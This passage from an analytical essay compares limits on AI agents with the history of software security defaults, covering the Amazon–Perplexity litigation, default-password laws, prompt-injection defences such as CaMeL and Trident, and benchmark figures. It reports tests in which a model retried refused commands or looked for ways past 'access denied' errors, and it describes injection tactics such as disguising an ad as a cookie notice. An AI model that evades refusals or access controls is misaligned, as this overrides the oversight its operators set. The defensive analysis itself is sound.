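On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until a court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", which would probably break federal and Californian computer hacking laws. The order, quoted in Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected that way.

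Perplexity argued that the order would make it lose its "first-mover advantage" in AI shopping. Chesney was not persuaded, since Comet would still work on the rest of the web. But she suspended her order for seven days to allow an appeal, and the appeals court suspended it again on 16 March, a day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), so the injunction never took effect.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it on 4 August. Smith (2026) gave the three judges' reasons in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The federal law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that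 the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool.

They were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, because if Perplexity were guilty of hacking, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping it.

Chesney had relied on an older software case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and it used its customers' Facebook accounts with their permission. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the 2016 ruling held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after a written demand to stop is unauthorised access. Smith replied that the court had assumed in 2016, without examining the question, that Power was the one accessing Facebook.

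A court can be slow even when the company that sues eventually wins. Facebook sued Power in December 2008, and the appeals court ruled in Facebook's favour more than seven years later, long after Power had gone out of business. Amazon got its injunction in 125 days but lost it before it changed anything.

The case is also a doubtful example of a court enforcing safety. Amazon cited research on Comet's security flaws, but its own expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks, and only one of his examples involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity says it has fixed the problems. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its own AI products and advertising income, because "AI agents don't have eyeballs". Amazon may have been concerned about both security and its business. The judges thought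 an injunction would reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create a new set of rules for agents or decide whether Perplexity might be liable for Comet's actions in other ways, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

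Eleven days later Amazon filed a revised complaint, which Constantin notes now relies on contract law. If that argument succeeds, shops could keep agents out by banning them in their terms of service. Amazon's technical blocks are faster but may not last, because an agent that looks like an ordinary browser can return. Amazon blocked Comet for a while, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the user-agent string to get back in.

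### Laws on defaults

Lawmakers have regulated default settings directly, although they took much longer to act than Microsoft did after Blaster. In autumn 2016 attackers used malware called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices. Mirai got in by trying about 60 common username and password pairs, many of them factory defaults. In October the attackers used the devices to flood a company that directed much of the internet's traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach.

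Most victims of attacks from connected devices, such as cameras, were not the manufacturers' customers. A camera's owner might not notice that it was attacking anyone, so customers gave manufacturers little reason to pay for better security. The British government tried a voluntary code in 2018 and then decided that too few companies were following it. Since 29 April 2024, British law has required every new connected device to have its own password or let the user set one. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

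The ban came seven and a half years after Mirai, but the two are strongly linked because the law prohibits the weakness that Mirai exploited. The law applies to every manufacturer that sells in Britain, so careful manufacturers no longer lose sales to careless ones. It doesn't change devices that people already owned.

The EU's broader Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software, including programs that customers install, and requires manufacturers to sell them with a "secure by default configuration". The European Commission cited WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, when it proposed the law in 2022. Companies have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, but the duty on defaults doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, more than ten years after WannaCry.

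The Act doesn't say what a secure default is for an agent. A regulator might conclude that an agent should ask before running a command. Anthropic could cite its own tests in response, in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The vendor judges first, in an assessment of its product's risks, so the duty may rule out careless defaults without determining which careful default is best. The Act also applies more clearly to an agent that people install than to one they use only through a website.

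### Liability and the Federal Trade Commission

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove easily, a court can presume the defect. The directive also covers defects caused by missing security updates.

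This remedy follows from Anderson's argument, since it moves losses to the company that could have prevented them. But it covers only death and injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. An agent's maker may therefore have to pay if the agent deletes someone's family photographs, but not for a leak by itself, such as sending their bank statement to a stranger in the plumber example. Data-protection law may give the victim of a leak another claim.

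In the earlier example of two vendors, each bore 10 of the 40 in harm it caused by shipping, and would have withheld the feature only if it bore more than 20. Suppose the directive covers half of the other 30, and victims recover two-thirds of that. The vendor then bears another 10, for a total of 20, and is indifferent between shipping and withholding. If victims recovered any less, the vendor would still ship. Many people won't sue over a small loss, so the directive may change the riskiest products but leave most defaults unchanged.

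The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It used this power against ASUS, whose home routers had an internet file-sharing feature with default settings that could give anyone online access to the owner's files without a password. In February 2014 attackers got into the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. ASUS settled with the FTC two years later and agreed to run a security programme with independent audits for 20 years. The FTC's complaint described the default settings in detail, so there is good evidence linking them to the settlement. However, the settlement required oversight of how ASUS managed security and did not set the defaults for its later products.

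The FTC is now investigating AI companies. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the commission had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, in an inquiry that began that summer. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, but neither company has announced such a change.

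### Delay and duration

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 is the only AI intervention that has clearly made a vendor change a product on sale. Anthropic added a classifier to get the order lifted. The banks have changed how they use agents, and Amazon has changed what Muse can do in its shop. Apple's plan, the court case, the two EU laws and the FTC's inquiry have not yet led to any known change in an agent. Some vendors may already be preparing for the EU rules, but this would be hard to see from outside.

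Microsoft's long-lasting defaults all followed attacks, and they also inconvenienced few customers. Most customers didn't need to receive programs by email, run a web server or accept incoming connections, and those who did could get an exception. Vista's prompts, by contrast, interrupted almost everyone, and Microsoft loosened them soonest.

The table ranks the changes by delay, shortest first, and by how long they have lasted. Older changes have had more time to last, so the British password law ranks below the macro policy on duration mainly because it is newer.

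| Intervention | Kind of pressure | Delay | How long it lasted, to December 2026 | Rank by duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox makes Java click-to-play, 2013 | Platform owner | About a day | Almost 14 years, counting Java's later removal | 4 |
| Order against Fable 5, 2026 | Government | 3 days after launch | 19 days | 8 |
| Outlook blocks risky attachments, 2000 | Damage | 5 weeks | 26 years, still in force | 1 |
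| Banks restrict their own agents, 2026 | Business customers | Up to 4 months | Too recent to judge | – |
| Injunction against Comet, 2026 | Court | 8 months after launch | Never took effect | 9 |
| Windows XP turns its firewall on, 2004 | Damage | 12 months | 22 years, still in force | 3 |
| Policy to block macros, 2016 | Administrator control | About 15 months | 10 years, still optional | 5 |
| Windows Server leaves out IIS by default, 2003 | Damage and threat of lost customers | 21 months | 23 years, still in force | 2 |
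| Vista asks before system changes, 2007 | Platform owner | 5 years after XP's launch | Under 3 years before Microsoft loosened it | 6 |
| Britain bans shared default passwords, 2024 | Law | 7.5 years | 2.6 years, still in force | 7 |

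## How far does the software record apply to AI agents?

The restrictions that have lasted for decades, such as Outlook's block on risky attachments and the Windows firewall, are all on older software. Several security writers think AI agents closely resemble that software. If they are right, its history is a fair guide to how long limits on agents will last.

### Windows 95 and the mixing of instructions with data

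Steve Newman compared AI agents to Windows 95 in a 2025 essay for Second Thoughts. Any Windows 95 program could do anything to any data on the computer. Developers relied on this, so closing off access would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies instead blocked one virus technique at a time, and virus writers found others. When antivirus programs began checking whether program files had grown, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused space inside them. Microsoft never repaired Windows 95 but moved its customers to the separate Windows NT line, which took until Windows XP became common in the 2000s. Newman considers agents "fundamentally insecure for precisely the same reason", because the flexibility that makes them useful also lets attackers misuse them.

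Eric Lawrence's *AI Injection Attacks* traces the problem further back, to the way most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. If an attacker sends more data than a program has room for, the computer may run the excess as instructions. About 20 years ago, processors gained a feature that marks parts of memory as data only. Web pages have a similar weakness because they mix text with scripts, so an attacker who gets a script into a page can run it in other visitors' browsers. A language model likewise receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text.

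The main challenge to this comparison comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. A language model has no such distinction between commands and data, since it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, and he advises limiting what a system can do while it handles a stranger's text. In the plumber example, an agent reading reviews would have no access to the bank statement.

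Lawrence says he doesn't know whether a language model could keep instructions and data apart. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of the security group OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026. Without a complete fix, agents will need restrictions for longer than databases did, but vendors could still drop them and accept the risk.

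Serious attacks may also come sooner for agents than they did for personal computers. Newman knew of no real prompt injection attacks in 2025, apart from clumsy ones such as research papers with hidden text meant to get a good review from AI tools. This didn't surprise him, because viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale. But by August 2026, 19 months after OpenAI launched Operator, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Vendors had already loosened several limits by then, whereas Microsoft's most durable defaults all followed large attacks. A serious outbreak could still make vendors restore some of the limits they have dropped.

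### Closer rivals and fewer old files

Macros lasted mainly because Microsoft's customers depended on old files that used them. The same dependence later helped Microsoft keep the macro block despite complaints, because it dominated office software and a company that disliked the block couldn't easily move its spreadsheets elsewhere. AI vendors have close rivals, and a request in plain English works in any vendor's agent. A customer who finds one agent too restrictive can switch within minutes, so any limit that customers notice is less durable.

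Competition may also make agents harder to trick. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's figures, in which attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the best model from another company) and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5% for its new model and 27.0% for Sol. The different scores for Sol show that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, buyers now have some evidence of which agents are safer, unlike Anderson's used-car buyers. Competition may therefore weaken limits that interrupt people but strengthen defences against prompt injection, which don't interrupt them.

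The lack of old files makes it easier to tighten an agent's limits. A blocked macro stops working until someone rewrites it, but an agent can look for another way to do the job. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found a safer way after four of Auto-review's seven refusals. A restriction is more likely to last if a refusal disrupts the user's work so little.

An agent can also look for a way around a restriction, so how well the restriction works depends partly on the agent's behaviour, which was never true of macros. OpenAI tested what its models did just after Auto-review refused a command. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was something like an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly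 low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards.

### A function most customers want

Most Office users never needed macros, so the 2022 block took away nothing they used, but people buy an agent because it acts for them. In this respect, agents are more like Flash, which almost everyone used, than Java, which browser makers blocked by default almost four years before Flash.

OpenAI made Lockdown Mode, which turns off agent mode and live web access, optional because it believes most people don't need the protection. Microsoft, by contrast, could block macros by default because most people could do without them.

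A general limit on acting is therefore likely to be less durable than the limit on macros. Narrower limits have better prospects because they can block things few customers want, such as an agent reading the advertisements on a page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that lists the websites relevant to each task. On some of these sites the agent can only read, while on others it can also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed to read the recipe site and fill a basket at a grocery site, but not to open the user's email. It doesn't receive parts of a page that come from unlisted sites.

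Google launched a simpler version without a separate list of read-only sites, and planned to adjust it to "reduce unnecessary friction". This may help explain why, a few weeks later, the University of Washington researchers found that Gemini in Chrome still met the conditions for an attack across websites.

### Is there a safer substitute?

Browser makers could drop plug-ins once HTML5 did most of the same work. The equivalent for agents would be a design in which a stranger's text can't change what the agent does. The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It would handle the plumber example roughly like this:

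1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find a well-reviewed plumber, get the email address and send a request for a quote.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the reviews and fills in the missing details, such as the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and refuses any step that uses untrusted text in a way the rules forbid.

The hidden instruction to attach a bank statement has no effect, because the program has no step that attaches a file. An attacker might still get the second model to return the wrong address, which is why the rules in the third step matter. Strict rules may block even a legitimate email, because the plumber's address came from a stranger's page.

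This approach works badly when the agent can't plan until it has read something. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. The paper compares several designs on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and ReplanInject. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks have a plan that depends on what the agent reads. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on text that an attacker could have altered. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

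| Design | AgentDojo tasks finished, without attacks | ReplanInject tasks finished, under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded if the user approved everything | Approval requests per attacked ReplanInject task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.6% | 58.9% | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 8.8% | 0% | – |
| FIDES, with approvals | 84.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 1.46 |
| Trident | 79.4% | 64.4% | 3.4% | 1.18 |

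CaMeL stopped every attack but finished few of the ReplanInject tasks. With an older model, GPT-4.1, it finished 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 of the unfinished runs, its rules blocked a step because it depended on untrusted text, even though the step contained nothing from the attacker.

FIDES labels data by how much it can be trusted and, in this version, asks the user to approve steps that would break its rules. It finished the most tasks under attack. But in 90% of its runs, the model choosing the next step had read free text derived from untrusted material. After that, the user's approval was the only check.

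Trident keeps the caterer's email away from the planning model. The planner instead sends queries to a second model, such as whether the email contains an invoice, and each query has a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and the planner has a limited budget of bits. With a budget of *b* bits, an attacker who controls the email can choose between at most 2^*b* courses of action, or 1,024 for ten bits. A computer has checked the proof of this limit.

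This guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. A typical ReplanInject task used at least 24 bits, counting signals such as refusals, and 24 bits are enough to distinguish almost 17 million courses of action. Most of the protection in the tests came from hiding the text, rules that a third model wrote before the agent read any untrusted text, and the user's approvals.

No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident when the user refused every request that named the attacker's target. Real users are less reliable. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, about 2.9% of the attacks would succeed, compared with 3.4% if the user approved everything. But people may pay more attention to one request per task than to the fiftieth in a session.

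The comparison has other weaknesses. Trident's developers also created ReplanInject, and they avoided the newest models, which resist most of the attacks in such tests. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without added defences. Before ReplanInject appeared, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) pointed out that existing tests offered no fair way to compare designs like CaMeL with models trained to resist attacks. *AgentAntibody* (2026) reports that nearly all the defences tested on AgentDyn, which also has open-ended tasks, were either insecure or severely overcautious.

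Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for everything the agent might encounter. These plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could steer the agent down a branch already in the plan, for example by disguising a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the protection can also fail when agents work together, because an attack on one CaMeL agent could influence what another did.

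Looser designs give up guarantees to keep the agent more useful. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and sends only short hints to another that can act. This greatly reduced successful attacks in tests, but a stronger attack might defeat it. Google also adopted only part of CaMeL's approach in Chrome. The planning model still reads web pages, but a second model that doesn't read them checks each proposed action.

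Agents therefore have a partial substitute, but it works worst on the open-ended jobs people most want to hand over. It is also more expensive. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject task, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 without a defence. A vendor that sold only such an agent would probably lose most of its customers to less cautious rivals, so for now limits on ordinary agents are less durable than the blocks on plug-ins. A bank that needs an agent for a few predictable tasks might still accept the cost. The substitute may also improve if a large company insists on it, since HTML5 video was immature too when Apple kept Flash off the iPhone.

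### Limits that can change overnight

Many of the earlier restrictions and repairs, such as those for AutoRun and Java, were slow to reach people who kept old versions of the software. AI vendors run their models, and often the checks on them, on their own servers, so a new limit can reach every customer at once. For the parts of an agent that run on the user's computer, Parker notes that Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes very quickly.

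A vendor can remove a limit just as fast. Trying a looser setting is also less risky, because the vendor can reverse the change if something goes wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped making auto mode the default for some scripted runs, 17 days after introducing that default. Customers can also no longer refuse a change by keeping an old version, as companies could with Office.

Limits on agents are therefore likely to change sooner than limits on installed software did, but they are also likely to cover a larger share of use while they last. Models that people download and run themselves are an exception.

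### Second models and better models

Antivirus programs checked macros, but they mainly looked for malicious code and couldn't check whether a user wanted what a macro did. With an AI agent, a second model can compare the agent's action with the user's request. Google's version of this second model receives only a description of the proposed action. If it rejects the action, the agent must plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user.

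The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's auto mode, which combines such a check with a scan of incoming material, stopped every attack on Opus 5 in one set of browser tests. Customers have little reason to remove a check they rarely notice, so it should last longer than an approval prompt. But the check also gives vendors a good argument for dropping the prompt, as Anthropic did.

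Improvements in the models strengthen that argument. A malicious macro was as dangerous in 2021 as in 1997 if someone enabled it, but newer models make fewer mistakes even without a restriction. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
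|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy reduced harmful outcomes by 10.8 percentage points with Sol but by only 0.4 with Astra, so a vendor might reasonably question whether it still justified interrupting customers. However, it still prevented more than a third of Astra's unauthorised transactions, which is a reason to keep asking customers before purchases. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

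Resistance to attacks has also improved. In late 2025, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That test differed from the ones in 2026. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% with Sol to 99.79% with Astra. If Astra's users encountered a million such attacks, about 2,100 would still succeed. Better models therefore weaken the case for a restriction while some of the danger remains.

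### Exploited features that vendors kept

Macros, ActiveX, Java, Flash and AutoRun are famous partly because vendors eventually restricted them. Studying only these cases makes restriction look like the normal result of abuse, even though attackers also exploited features that vendors never switched off.

| Feature | How attackers used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts in web pages | They planted scripts in pages that other people opened | Browser makers added filters and a protection that websites can choose to use, but scripts still run by default |
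| Database queries built from what visitors type | They typed commands that the database obeyed | Developers adopted safer queries and kept SQL |
| Windows 95 programs' access to every file | They wrote viruses that could damage anything on the computer | Microsoft moved its customers to another system over several years |
| Links in emails | They led people to malicious websites | Links still work by default |

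Some of the protections were temporary. Google, for example, removed Chrome's filter for malicious scripts in 2019. Other protections were slow to arrive. David C writes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. He fears prompt injection will follow the same pattern, though he rejects the comparison with SQL injection as a guide to fixing it.

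Nearly everyone relied on these four features, directly or through the websites and programs they used. Vendors and developers kept the features and tried to make them safer, which is also what AI companies are doing with agents. The famous cases therefore probably make restrictions on agents look more durable than they will be. Nobody has a complete list of exploited features, so we can't calculate what share of them vendors restricted. That share would also depend on the date, since a list made in 2023 would have included ActiveX in Office among the features still on by default, a year before Microsoft began to disable it.

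The AI cases have the opposite bias, toward limits that changed. Users argued publicly about Bing's turn limits and Claude Code's prompts, and vendors announced the changes, while a limit that stays in place attracts little attention. For example, few people have written about the rule that ChatGPT's Chrome extension must ask every time before reading a user's browsing history. The AI record is also short, since Bing Chat's first limit was set less than four years ago. About the same length of time after the Concept virus appeared in 1995, around the Melissa outbreak, many Word users still had only a warning they could turn off.
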